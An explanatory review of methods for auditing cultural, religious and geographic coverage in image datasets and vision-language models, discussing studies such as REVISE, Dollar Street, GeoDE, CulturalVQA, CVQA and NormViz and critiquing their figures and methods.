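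Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *REVISE*, found signs of the same pattern in YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million items from Flickr. They used their free program, also called REVISE, which takes a dataset and its annotations and reports unusual patterns in its objects, people and places. They estimated that tourists had taken most of the photographs for about 47% of the 196 countries. The estimate relies on tags and the language of the captions, so it could count a Moroccan who writes captions in French as a tourist. The team expected tourists' pictures to be more stereotyped, but the program found no notable difference between how locals and tourists portrayed the same country.

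REVISE also compares how often a tag occurs in different countries. "Mosque" made up 30 times as large a share of the tags on photographs from Iran as on those from elsewhere. This could mean that photographers overrepresent mosques when they depict Iran, or that Iran has a lot of mosques. Wang and colleagues leave that judgement to the user, who would need a separate estimate of how common mosques are in Iran.

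They also found that 58% of the pictures of people with darker skin in COCO came from North America and Europe, which is a reason not to use skin tone as a substitute for culture. A developer could add many more such pictures, meet a target for skin tone, and still have very few photographs of dress or ceremonies from Africa and South Asia.

### Checking the list of labels

Checking whether a label list includes an item is quick and gives a definite answer. The table shows whether each of eight items appears among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, COCO's 80 object types and the 601 object types that annotators marked with boxes in Open Images, as listed in Ultralytics' *Open Images V7 Dataset*.

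| Item | ImageNet (1,000) | COCO (80) | Open Images boxes (601) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosque | Yes | No | No |
| Church | Yes | No | No |
| Synagogue | No | No | No |
| Menorah | No | No | No |
| Prayer rug | Yes | No | No |
| Abaya | Yes | No | No |
| Sari | No | No | No |
| Turban | No | No | No |

The Open Images box labels include "Christmas tree", "cowboy hat" and "sombrero", but not "turban". Google's published hierarchy for these labels divides "hat" into cowboy hat, fedora, sombrero and sun hat, so the closest label for a turban is "hat" or "clothing". ImageNet has no turban category either, although it distinguishes 118 breeds of dog. Open Images also has a separate, much longer list of 20,638 labels for whole images, which may include items that have no box label.

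Eight items are too few to compare how well the lists cover different religions. Among these eight, ImageNet covers the Muslim items better than the Jewish ones, but its list also includes "stupa" and "monastery", and choosing eight other items would change the pattern.

Researchers often blame such omissions on English. Hugging Face describes ImageNet as an attempt to cover most English nouns, and such a list leaves things out for several reasons. Some objects have no everyday English name. English speakers would probably call a gele, the stiff headwrap that many Yoruba women wear to weddings, a "headwrap", and so group it with many other garments. Sometimes one English word covers things that other languages name separately. "Sari", for example, covers draping styles that have their own names in Marathi or Bengali. Many customs are actions, and some of these have no single English noun,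 such as touching an elder's feet as a greeting, which is common in much of India. ImageNet's builders translated the search terms, but this only found more pictures of things that already had English names.

English does not explain the gaps in the table, however, because "synagogue", "menorah", "sari" and "turban" are all ordinary English nouns. ImageNet missed them by chance, since its categories were selected largely at random, and COCO's list of 80 everyday objects leaves out nearly everything.

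Counting by label also misses items in pictures labeled as something else. For example, some of the men in ImageNet's "groom, bridegroom" category may well be wearing turbans.

### Searching the captions

For models that learn from captions, researchers can search the captions for a word and count the matches, as some have done for assistive devices. This measures how often captions name an item, which may matter more for a model like CLIP than how often the item is visible in the images.

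However, a word search of captions misses some items that appear in the pictures and counts others that don't. It misses a menorah in a photograph captioned "Grandma's house, second night". It also misses alternative names and spellings, such as "hanukkiah" or "saree", and names in other scripts, unless the researcher adds them to the search. It wrongly counts a shop's photograph of a closed gift box if the caption includes "brass menorah".

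Words with several meanings cause the largest errors. When Naggita and colleagues searched Flickr for "Chad", only 5% of the results with coordinates came from Chad and 55% came from the United States, presumably because Chad is also a man's name. Nearly a third of the results for "Guinea" came from Papua New Guinea. Wang and colleagues found that the tag "dish" tended to mean food in photographs from Eastern Asia, but often meant a plate or a satellite dish elsewhere. Searches for "habit", "stole" or "temple" will have the same problem. Reading a random sample of the matches shows how many are wrong, but doesn't show which pictures the search missed.

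### Asking people to look

People can find items that have no label or caption, but this is expensive. Mousavi and colleagues devised a way to reduce the cost. They show a worker 50 photographs at once and ask whether at least one contains, say, a woman. If the answer is no, all 50 are ruled out with a single question. If it is yes, they split the set in half and ask again about each half. They stop when they have found enough examples to reach the threshold, or when too few photographs remain to reach it.

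A trial of this method on Amazon Mechanical Turk used 1,522 portraits, 215 of them of women, and a threshold of 50. It took 74 questions, compared with 342 when asking about one photograph at a time. Three workers answered each question, and the majority decided. Across all trials, 1.36% of individual answers were wrong.

Almost anyone can say whether a portrait appears to show a woman, but far fewer could pick out payot or tell a diya from other small oil lamps. A worker who doesn't know what a mezuzah is will answer no to every set. One wrong no removes up to 50 photographs, so the method suits well-known items best. A researcher could show example pictures first or hire members of the group in question, at higher cost.

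Annotators also guess when a picture doesn't contain the answer. Wang and colleagues looked at people in Open Images who appeared too small for anyone to judge their gender, or whose faces a detector could not find. When annotators had given a gender anyway, it was male 69% of the time. Annotators may also guess when asked about religion. Naggita and colleagues note that religion and ethnicity can be difficult or impossible to determine by eye. It is safer to ask annotators whether a headscarf is visible than whether the woman wearing it is Muslim.

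### Letting software do the tagging

Software is the cheapest way to go through millions of pictures, but it is the least trustworthy way to count rare items. A tagger whose vocabulary lacks "menorah" will find no menorahs in any dataset, and one that has the word but often fails to apply it will undercount them. The count reflects the tagger's weaknesses as well as the contents of the data, and the tagger may have been trained on data with the same gaps.

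Labels can be missing from a dataset even when people check them, as in Open Images. Its builders collected the photographs from Flickr without a predefined list of class names or tags, so that objects would occur at their natural frequencies (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018). This avoids the problem of searching noun by noun, but software then proposed the labels. In the first release, according to Google, human raters checked the software's suggestions for the validation set, which removed nearly all the wrong labels but did not restore the missing ones. If the software never suggested "menorah" for a picture, no rater could confirm it. Google also reported that labels with more images were generally more accurate, so the counts are probably least reliable for the rarest items.

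Taggers can also find too many. Mousavi and colleagues ran DeepFace, a widely used face-analysis program, on 3,000 portraits of which only 20 were of women. Its accuracy was 96.5%, which sounds excellent. But its precision for women, meaning the share of the portraits it labelled female that really were, was 8%. Together the two figures imply the following counts:

| | Labelled female | Labelled male |
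|---|---|---|
| 20 women | 8 | 12 |
| 2,980 men | 92 | 2,888 |

The program missed more than half of the women but still reported 100, five times the true number. A researcher who trusted that count and required at least 50 women would have wrongly concluded that the data had enough. The same thing could happen with any rare item, because even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them when nearly every picture shows something else. A tagger that mistook one candelabrum in twenty for a menorah would mislabel 500 out of 10,000 candelabra.

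Mousavi and colleagues suggest using the software for a first pass and having people check its results. They also have people search the photographs the software rejected, unless the first pass has already found enough confirmed examples. This second search protects against an undercount but is the expensive part.

### Web-scale and closed datasets

These methods are harder to apply to the datasets used to train current models. In a dataset of 400 million pictures, the size of CLIP's, workers would have to look at nearly every picture to show that menorahs are uncovered, which means about 8 million sets of 50. With three answers per set at five cents each, the lower of the two rates that Mousavi and colleagues paid, checking for this one item would cost about $1.2 million.

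Sampling takes less work but is unreliable for rare things. If one picture in a million shows a menorah, the dataset has 400 of them, many times the threshold of 30, but a random sample of 100,000 pictures has only about a one-in-ten chance of including any. In practice, an audit on this scale has to start with a caption search or an automatic tagger. People then check a sample of the pictures it selects and a sample of those it leaves out.

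Counting requires access to the data. OpenAI did not release CLIP's training pairs, and the companies behind the leading chat assistants do not publish theirs. Outsiders therefore can't know how many pictures of an item a dataset holds, what the captions call it, how many pictures a filter removed, or how often training repeated the rest. Published rules for building a dataset help only a little. CLIP's data was capped at 20,000 pairs per search term, for example, but the cap guarantees no minimum number of menorah pictures, and the total could exceed 20,000 because some could also have come in under "Hanukkah" or "candle".

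Researchers can count how often an item appears in an open collection from the web and assume that a closed collection is similar. This assumption is weaker for newer models, whose developers add licensed or synthetic pictures and use other models to rewrite captions. Researchers cannot infer the count from a model's answers either, because a model can fail on a common item or succeed on a rare one. Developers could publish counts for a list of items without releasing the pictures, though the counts would be only as accurate as the caption search or tagger that produced them.

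## Testing the same category on photos from different places

People who cannot see a closed system's training data can still test it on new photographs. In one common test, researchers choose a label the system can already give, such as "bridegroom" or "soap", collect photographs of examples from several countries, and compare the results. Because the same label is available for every photograph, a missing label cannot explain differences between countries. These differences may still come from the training data, the objects' appearance, the quality of the photographs or errors in the test's own labels.

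### Bridegrooms and chain mail

Shankar and colleagues found that only about 2% of the photographs with known locations in ImageNet and Open Images came from India. They also tested a classifier trained on each dataset. For this test, they asked crowdworkers in Hyderabad to find web images that matched given labels and came from a community the workers identified with. Spot checks suggested that the images for "bridegroom" did show traditions common in India. Other labels, such as "infielder" (a baseball position) and "Captain America", were too American for this method to work.

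Both classifiers gave "groom, bridegroom" a much lower probability on the Hyderabad pictures than on the standard test pictures. The ImageNet classifier often labelled the men "chain mail", a kind of armour, and others "cloth", "academic gown" or "vestment". These are mostly things people wear, which suggests that the wedding clothes caused the errors.

The saliency maps did not fit that explanation. In every picture the researchers checked, the man's face, not his clothes, most affected the wrong label. Some Indian bridegrooms wear a sehra, a veil of beads or flowers that hangs over the face, so a map that highlights the face could also be highlighting dress. Or the classifier may rely on faces in all wedding photographs. Maps for correctly labelled bridegrooms would help to test these explanations, but Shankar and colleagues do not report any.

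Shankar and colleagues also tested web photographs from 15 countries. Photographs of bridegrooms from the United States and Australia mostly received high probabilities, while the probabilities for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan were spread much more evenly. Results for some other labels hardly varied by country. They take this as a sign that the training data represents those labels better, but some kinds of people may look more alike around the world. Police uniforms, for instance, probably vary less than wedding clothes.

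The researchers acknowledge that image classifiers helped select the test pictures. The Hyderabad workers used web search, which relies partly on classifiers, and another classifier had already labelled the photographs in the 15-country set. Any bridegroom this classifier missed never entered the test, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. But if it mistook wedding guests for bridegrooms more often in Pakistan than in the United States, the gap would look larger. The paper plots probabilities instead of reporting error rates, so it does not show how often either classifier fails on Indian bridegrooms.

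### The Inclusive Images competition

Google's *Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition* (Doshi, 2018) showed four wedding photographs with the labels that a classifier trained on Open Images gave them. The classifier did not properly apply wedding-related labels to traditions from different parts of the world. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI has a culturally biased worldview*, a standard system could recognise a bride in a white dress but not one in a sari. These examples are illustrations, and four photographs are too few to establish an error rate.

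The competition tested whether better algorithms could make up for skewed data. Entrants had to train their models from scratch on Open Images alone, then label photographs donated by volunteers around the world. Google did not reveal which regions the photographs came from, and the rules banned any use of a picture's location.

Ostyakov and Nikolenko (2019), in *Adapting Convolutional Neural Networks for Geographical Domain Shift*, describe the winning entry. There were 7,178 possible labels, and a picture could have several. The scoring combined precision with recall, which is the share of the right labels that a system finds:

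F₂ = (5 × precision × recall) / (4 × precision + recall).

The result runs from 0 to 1 and depends more on recall. The organisers also released labels for 1,000 pictures from the first of two test sets. Ostyakov and Nikolenko used them to retrain only the last layer of their networks, which converts visual features into label scores. Their best single network scored as follows:

| | Open Images | First test set | Second test set |
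|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| After retraining | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

The network improved on the volunteers' photographs and got much worse on the old ones. Ostyakov and Nikolenko concluded that most things looked much the same in the new photographs, and that the main problem was a change in how often each label occurred. A network learns to favour common labels, so its score can fall where people photograph different things, even if it recognises each thing equally well. Testing one label at a time, as Shankar and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem.

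The retraining worked partly because the two test sets came from similar mixes of places, which the winners thought was probably unintentional. A system could also score well overall and still fail on wedding photos. Robitzki reported for the news site Futurism that only one of the top five teams had a system that correctly identified an Indian bride.

### Household goods

Most later tests use ordinary household objects, which are easier to collect in bulk. Many rely on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs taken in homes around the world. It lists each home's country and monthly income, measured by what the household consumes and adjusted for local prices. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used 20,455 of the pictures. The collection then covered 264 homes in 54 countries, and the researchers kept 117 classes after dropping abstract ones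 such as "most loved item". They tested commercial systems from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and a network trained on public data from Tencent.

Human judges decided whether any of a system's top five labels for each photograph matched the official one. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500. All six systems showed this pattern. Accuracy was also roughly 15 to 20 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. The systems suggested foods such as cheese and bread for a picture of soap from a home in Nepal.

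All the judges lived in the United States. A judge who did not recognise a product from another country might reject a correct label or accept a wrong one. DeVries and colleagues thought this effect was very small, but they based that on looking through examples rather than on a second set of judges.

Photographs of homes also differ in lighting, clutter and camera angle. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) controlled more of these differences by commissioning new pictures. More than 4,500 paid workers in six regions photographed 40 kinds of object with a phone app. Each object had to be well lit and unobstructed, and had to fill at least a quarter of the picture. The 61,940 photographs cost $1.08 each and are spread roughly evenly over the regions and objects. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP and of a classifier trained on part of ImageNet.

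| Region | ImageNet classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69.9% | 85.8% |
| Americas (Central and South) | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 84.0% |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3% | 81.9% |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 79.9% |
| Africa | 62.7% | 78.7% |

CLIP is much more accurate overall, but both models have an accuracy gap of about 7 percentage points between Europe and Africa. The gaps are far wider for some objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves from the Americas but 67% of those from East Asia, and 88% of fences from Europe but about 60% of those from Africa and Southeast Asia. Accuracy differed by region more than chance would explain for 31 of the 40 objects, or for 21 under a stricter test that accounts for the number of comparisons.

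One of the 40 classes is "religious building". CLIP tended to apply that label to ordinary houses, particularly in Asia. This error adds a religious meaning instead of erasing one, and it could feed a stereotype of Asia as a land of temples. The class can't be used to test whether a system can distinguish one faith's buildings from another's, because Ramaswamy and colleagues merged "stupa", "temple", "church", "mosque" and "chapel" into it. They had also found that "hijab" was among the tags whose pictures varied most by region, but the final list has only "hat". Worn garments would have been hard to include anyway, because the instructions told workers to avoid photographing people.

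Dollar Street is no better for this purpose, because its 117 classes include jackets, jewellery and rugs but no religious objects or ceremonies. A lower score on photos of soap from Nepal is evidence about region and income, but it doesn't show how the system would handle a Hindu shrine in the same house.

### CLIP on Dollar Street

In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) tested CLIP on a larger version of Dollar Street, with 38,479 pictures from 63 countries. They dropped 19 topics as too subjective, including "icons" and "idols". If those topics included any pictures of household religious images, the test excluded them.

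For each remaining topic, the researchers ranked every picture by how similar CLIP scored it to the topic's name, then kept as many of the top pictures as there were correct ones. Recall for an income group is the share of its correct pictures that were kept. CLIP missed more than four in five pictures from the poorest quarter of the data. For "toilet paper", recall was 7.3% in the poorest quarter and rose with income to 36.7%, 69.9% and 86.5% in the other three. Larger versions of CLIP also gave their lowest average similarity scores to the poorest quarter.

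The very poor toilet paper result partly reflects what is in the photos. Some show grass, leaves, newspaper or water, because Dollar Street's photographers recorded whatever a household used for the purpose. A system that labels a leaf "leaf" has identified the object correctly, but its answer still counts as an error. High scores can also be misleading. CLIP scored well on the topic "get water" when a lake or puddle was visible, whether or not anyone was fetching water.

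### Separating the causes

The effects of region and income are hard to separate in Dollar Street. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) reports that the dataset has no pictures from low-income homes in Europe, and that only 280 of its 3,864 pictures from Africa come from high-income homes. Comparing Europe with Africa therefore largely means comparing richer homes with poorer ones. To address this, DeVries and colleagues repeated their analysis on 2,221 pictures from India alone. Accuracy still tended to rise with income, so location is not the only cause of the differences in accuracy.

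Gustafson and colleagues looked for the visual differences behind the errors. Annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical examples of the same class and marked how each differed, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, background and texture. The researchers then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

error ratio = (share of mistakes with the factor − share of all pictures with it) / share of all pictures with it.

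CLIP's mistakes on pictures from low-income homes were most strongly associated with unusual texture, partly hidden objects and darker lighting. Annotators marked unusual texture in 10.2% of low-income pictures and 2.0% of high-income ones. For sofas in Africa, texture had a ratio of 7.2, which measures how much more common it was among the mistakes than among all pictures. A factor present in 10% of all pictures and 20% of the mistakes would have a ratio of 1.

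The method is somewhat circular. The "typical" examples were mostly pictures that another classifier had labelled correctly with the most confidence, so the annotators were judging how much other pictures differed from ones a classifier could already label. Changing the model gives better evidence. A network trained to rely less on texture had the correct label among its top five for 29.3% of the low-income pictures marked for texture, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary network. This is a real improvement, but the network still failed on about 70% of those pictures.

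Image resolution explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. The number of training pictures in a class explained little more. Its correlation with accuracy was below 0.25 for every model checked, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation at most. This weakens the claim that scarcity causes failure but does not refute it, because the count covers a whole class, and a class with 1,000 pictures of sofas may have almost none from Africa.

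Bad labels are another likely cause. DeVries and colleagues noticed that pictures labeled "refrigerator" from poorer homes sometimes showed pots and pans used to keep things cool. Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disputed the official label on 18.1% of the pictures. When the researchers showed the disputed pictures to people in several countries, those from the region where a picture was taken rejected its label 49.1% of the time, and those from elsewhere 46.8%. Outsiders' unfamiliarity with local objects therefore does not explain most of the disagreement. This also makes DeVries and colleagues' reliance on American judges less worrying. For disputed "refrigerator" pictures, the rejection rate was 83.5%.

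Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Culture Affordance Atlas* that about 38% of Dollar Street labels are mismatched. The figure is rough because they relied on AI models to name the objects and spot most of the mismatches. Even a much lower rate could matter if the wrong labels were concentrated in poor homes. Suppose a system correctly names 90% of the objects in both rich and poor homes, but the official label is wrong for 2% of the pictures from rich homes and 15% of those from poor homes. If each wrong label turns a correct answer into a recorded error, measured accuracy is 88.2% for rich homes and 76.5% for poor ones. This gap of nearly 12 points is larger than the one DeVries and colleagues found by income, even though the system works equally well in both groups.

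Label error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. GeoDE's workers photographed the objects they were asked for and a quality team checked every picture, yet a gap remained. Label error is also less of a concern in the bridegroom tests. Unlike a pot labeled as a refrigerator, which fits the category only loosely, a man getting married in a sherwani, a long formal coat, is a bridegroom by any definition.

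### Newer models

Better models have not reliably closed the accuracy gap between regions. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models. As accuracy on ImageNet rose, the gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street widened, because accuracy improved almost twice as fast on the European pictures. The best CLIP model had a gap of 17 points.

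Some widening is expected, since a model that is wrong nearly everywhere cannot have a large gap. But the gap on GeoDE showed no such trend, and it was only 6.5 points for the same CLIP model. Part of the difference may be due to GeoDE's cleaner photographs and labels, and part to its photographers, who all had smartphones and so probably included few people from the very poorest households.

Retests from 2025 show modest progress. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes the family of models that supplies Qwen3-VL's image encoder. For one of the family's larger versions, the widest accuracy gap between income groups on Dollar Street was 28.1 points, compared with 29.2 for the matching version of the original SigLIP. *DINOv3* (2025), on an image model from Meta, reports accuracy 23% lower for the low-income group than for the highest-income group. The relative difference between Europe and Africa was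 over 14%, down from more than 17% for the model's predecessor, DINOv2.

Comparing these figures with the 10 points from 2019 does not show that the problem has grown. DeVries and colleagues used different income groups, and their human judges counted an answer as correct if any of five labels fitted. SigLIP 2's score counts only the top choice from a fixed list, which makes errors more likely.

*STAMP* (2026) presents a way to predict how well a model will do on unfamiliar pictures. In its test on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs, the models it ranked highest were more accurate for every income group, but the gain in percentage points was larger for richer homes.

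SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 are image encoders, not complete chat assistants. The gap could be smaller in a complete assistant, whose language model might use the rest of a room to identify a straw mat as someone's bed. Dollar Street has no bridegroom class, so none of these retests updates the 2017 result on wedding dress.

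## Testing models on named garments, religious objects and customs

Tests on soap and stoves reveal little about how a model handles a menorah or a sehra. Several newer benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) cover items that belong to particular cultures. Most use visual question answering, in which a model receives a photograph and a question about it, then writes an answer or picks one from a list.

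The questions test two skills, naming an item and explaining what it means. A model that answers "menorah" has shown the first. To explain why one of the nine lights stands apart, it has to draw on the fact that people use that light, the shamash, to light the others. A model might have either skill without the other. For example, it might explain the shamash correctly but fail to recognise a menorah in a photograph.

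### How researchers build a benchmark

Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024) describe CulturalVQA in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*. The dataset has 2,378 questions about 2,328 photographs from 11 countries. They started with CANDLE, a collection of statements about cultures that software had extracted from web pages, and took pictures from the same pages. They used CLIP to discard pictures that did not match the statements. Annotators who came from each country, or had lived there for at least 18 months, wrote questions that insiders would find easy and outsiders hard. They skipped about a fifth of the pictures as irrelevant or unfamiliar. Up to five people answered each question in a few words, using local names such as "naan" instead of "Indian bread".

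The CLIP filter could make the test too easy by removing items that CLIP does not recognise. Awal and colleagues consider the risk of bias minimal, because the pictures came from pages about culture and the filter kept 96% of the relevant ones in a trial. But the 4% it removed may well have included some of the most obscure items.

Free-text answers also have to be graded. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, compared each answer with the human ones. Its grades matched those of human judges 73% to 79% of the time, depending on which model wrote the answers, so a difference of a few points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

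For *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), contributors from 30 countries chose the subjects and wrote 10,374 questions, each in English and a local language, with one right answer and three plausible wrong ones. A second contributor checked each question. The organisers encouraged contributors to use their own photographs, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training, but also allowed openly licensed pictures from the web.

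*CultureVLM* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents CultureVerse, a benchmark covering 188 countries. To cover that many, the researchers automated most of the work. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked items out of Wikipedia articles and wrote multiple-choice questions about them, and the researchers took the pictures from Google Images. People then checked the test set, which covers 11,085 items.

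GlobalRG, from Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues (2024), in *From Local Concepts to Universals*, includes a task that reverses the usual one. The model receives a name, such as "bayong" (a Philippine bag), and has to draw a box around that object in a busy photograph. People from 15 countries found the 591 photographs and drew the correct boxes. The score for a box is

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area that they cover together,

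and the model passes if this is above 0.5. Two boxes of equal size must share more than two-thirds of their area to pass. Pointing at roughly the right part of the picture is not enough.

These benchmarks differ in how much they reveal about dress and religion:

| Benchmark | Main skill tested | How the results treat dress and religion |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalVQA | Naming and meaning, mixed | Clothing, rituals and traditions are separate |
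| CVQA | Naming and local knowledge, mixed | Clothing is grouped with objects and materials |
| CultureVerse | Naming and meaning, scored separately | Both are grouped with festivals, crafts, music and theatre |
| GlobalRG (boxes) | Matching a name to an object | Results are by country and region |

ALM-Bench covers about 100 languages, more than CVQA, and *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) uses both benchmarks to compare open models.

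### Clothing, rituals and food

GPT-4o was the best model on CulturalVQA, averaging 61%. Later papers often call it GPT-4V and give its range as 43% (Nigeria) to 72% (Canada), but the full results by country reach 76%, for Brazil.

*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) summarises CulturalVQA as showing that models do better on clothing and rituals than on food and drink, which suggests that dress and religion are not their weakest categories. This summary matches the original abstract, but in the detailed results GPT-4o scored about 63% on rituals, its best category, and only about 55% on clothing. The summary fits InternVL, the strongest open model in the test, which did best on clothing.

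Awal and colleagues also sorted the questions by what they asked, which helps explain the scores:

| Question | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing: name or type | 60.2% | 51.6% |
| Clothing: place or region | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Clothing: associated customs | 40.0% | 57.7% |
| Food: name or type | 63.1% | 41.9% |
| Rituals: celebrations | 86.8% | 64.2% |
| Rituals: beliefs and customs | 58.9% | 39.7% |

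GPT-4o named garments almost as well as foods but did much worse on the customs around clothing, such as what a feather headdress signifies. Its good result on rituals comes in large part from questions about celebrations, one of which asks which holiday season goes with the items in a picture (Christmas). It scored nearly 30 points lower on beliefs and customs. InternVL's lead on clothing customs may be noise, since clothing has the fewest questions of any category.

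The clothing questions do not seem to be harder in general. When Awal and colleagues scored one person's answer against the others', people got 72.7% on clothing and 71.1% on rituals. GPT-4o was about 18 points behind people on clothing but only 8 on rituals.

Scarcity in the training data doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way either. In a sample of 1.3 million items from LAION, a web collection used to train InternVL, the researchers counted captions containing the benchmark's answers and adjusted for the number of answers in each category. Food accounted for 46.6% of the adjusted total and clothing for 6.5%, yet InternVL did better on clothing than on food. The analysis compared five broad categories, so scarcity could still be linked to failure on individual garments.

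Results on CVQA are similar for older open models. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.8% on objects, materials and clothing, 50.4% on tradition, art and history, and 45.4% on food. On CultureVerse, GPT-4o scored 91.5% on the group that includes clothing and religion, compared with 89.5% on history and landmarks and 92.6% on nature, food and markets. None of these results shows a particular weakness on dress or religion as a whole. However, a model could have a high average for religion if it recognized cathedrals and Christmas but never a mezuzah.

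### Famous and less famous festivals

In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on individual festivals that look alike because they all involve fire. They used 77 photographs: 30 of Western festivals, 37 of non-Western ones and 10 of emergencies such as wildfires. The models had to name the event, so this is mainly a test of naming. The table shows how often three of the models were right.

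| Event | Where it comes from | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Opus | Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Man | United States | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Las Fallas | Spain | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Lewes Bonfire | England | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| Inti Raymi | Peru | 43% | 29% | 14% |
| Guy Fawkes Night | Britain | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Samhuinn | Scotland | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| Sadeh | Iran | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Huobajie | Yi people, China | 0% | 0% | 0% |

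The festivals' fame seems to fit these results better than the bias toward Western festivals that Yu and colleagues describe. Samhuinn, a Celtic fire festival, is as Western as Las Fallas, but the models did about as badly on it as on Sadeh. GPT-4o did better on Inti Raymi, an Inca sun festival, than on Guy Fawkes Night.

The samples are very small. Every model's score for Guy Fawkes Night is a multiple of a third, which suggests there may have been only three photographs. The labels also overlap, since the Lewes Bonfire is a Guy Fawkes celebration. The paper includes an example in which GPT-4o correctly names Huobajie, which is hard to reconcile with the model's 0% score for that festival.

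At least five of the nine models mistook an emergency for a festival. Qwen2.5-VL 72B labelled a wildfire as a festival and got three of the ten emergencies wrong. Across all nine models, about 10 of the 90 answers on emergencies were wrong. Yu and colleagues deliberately encouraged this mistake, as a stress test, by asking the models to identify "the cultural event or tradition" in the picture. A neutral question such as "What is shown in this image?" would probably produce fewer such errors, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would mislabel a fire in ordinary use.

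A benchmark made up of famous items would miss most of the failures in the table. For CultureVerse, Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep items that were "unique and very famous" in their country, and they chose the more common ones for the test set. The high scores on CultureVerse therefore show that models know a country's best-known symbols. An item also had to appear in at least two of a country's Wikipedia articles, so the benchmark would leave out the dress of a small religious community that appears in only one, and models could score much lower on it.

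### Knowing what an item means

CultureVerse has three kinds of question about each item. For a photograph of Peking opera, the naming question offers four kinds of Chinese opera as answers. The knowledge question asks which instrument traditionally accompanies the art form in the picture (the jinghu, a small fiddle). The scene reasoning question describes a situation and asks for an interpretation. GPT-4o scored 84.7% on naming, 90.9% on knowledge and 96.2% on scene reasoning.

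This result would be strange if the questions worked as intended, because a model should have to recognise the opera to answer questions about it. The wording of the scene question may explain it. The question mentions a performance with "vibrant costumes and symbolic gestures" and asks what the face paint and elaborate clothing might symbolise. The right answer is the character's status and role, and one wrong answer is the weather in the story. Anyone could get this right without the photograph. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it wrote the questions, although Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did not, shows the same pattern.

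Mistakes in CulturalVQA give better evidence that a model can name an object without explaining what it means. When asked what an item in a picture from Nigeria signified, people answered that it was a symbol of royalty, while GPT-4o answered "coral beads".

*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests meaning more strictly, using 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries that cover gestures, gifts, dining, festivals and religious practices. The images in each pair differ in one culturally important detail. In one image of a Japanese pair, a guest gives a plate decorated with four koi, which is offensive because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". In the other, the plate has three koi and the gift is unremarkable.

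The model receives one image at a time, along with the name of the country. It has to classify the behaviour as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral, and gets credit only if both images in a pair are right. Random guessing would succeed on one pair in nine, or about 11%. The best models did only moderately better:

| Model | Images only | Written descriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 40.8% |
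| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.0% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 37.2% |

Replacing the images with descriptions such as "a pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice" roughly doubled GPT-5.2's score, so part of the difficulty is seeing the relevant detail. But the model still failed on more than half the pairs. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that judging what the behaviour means is the hardest part.

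Some of the failures may also be due to fine distinctions between categories. Whether a gift is "meaningful" or "neutral" can be a matter of opinion, even though people from each country checked the images and the researchers kept only pairs on which a majority agreed. Because both answers in a pair must be right, a model's score for pairs can be much lower than its score on single images.

Only 7.2% of the pairs are real photographs. Software generated or edited the rest, partly because suitable photographs are hard to find. The three models that the researchers compared in detail scored 2 to 21 points lower on single real photographs than on single generated images. NormViz may therefore make the task look easier than it is with a user's own pictures.

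### Answering without looking

A model can guess the answers to some questions from the wording alone, without recognising anything in the picture. For example, one CulturalVQA question is "What are women obligated to wear?", and the accepted answers are "hijab" and "headscarf".

Awal and colleagues checked for this problem by giving GPT-4 the questions without the photographs. In two other versions, they added either the name of the country or the names of objects that Google Lens, an image search tool, had found in the picture. GPT-4 did clearly worse in all three versions than the model that saw the photographs, so the benchmark as a whole requires vision. But with the object names, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on Brazil. Many of the Brazilian questions may need only a rough idea of what is in the picture, which would help explain why GPT-4o got its highest score there.

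Multiple-choice questions also let models guess. LLaVA-1.5 scored 49.6% on CVQA when it could see the four options. When Romero and colleagues left the options out of the question and checked which of the four answers the model was most likely to write, it scored 30%, only five points above chance.

The choice of wrong answers also affects accuracy. *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify which country a photograph came from. Average accuracy was 27.7% with no options, 76.1% when the wrong options were four random countries, and 63.1% when they were neighbouring or culturally similar countries. This task doesn't test whether models can name a garment or explain its meaning, but accuracy could fall in the same way if the options for a sari were all South Asian garments.

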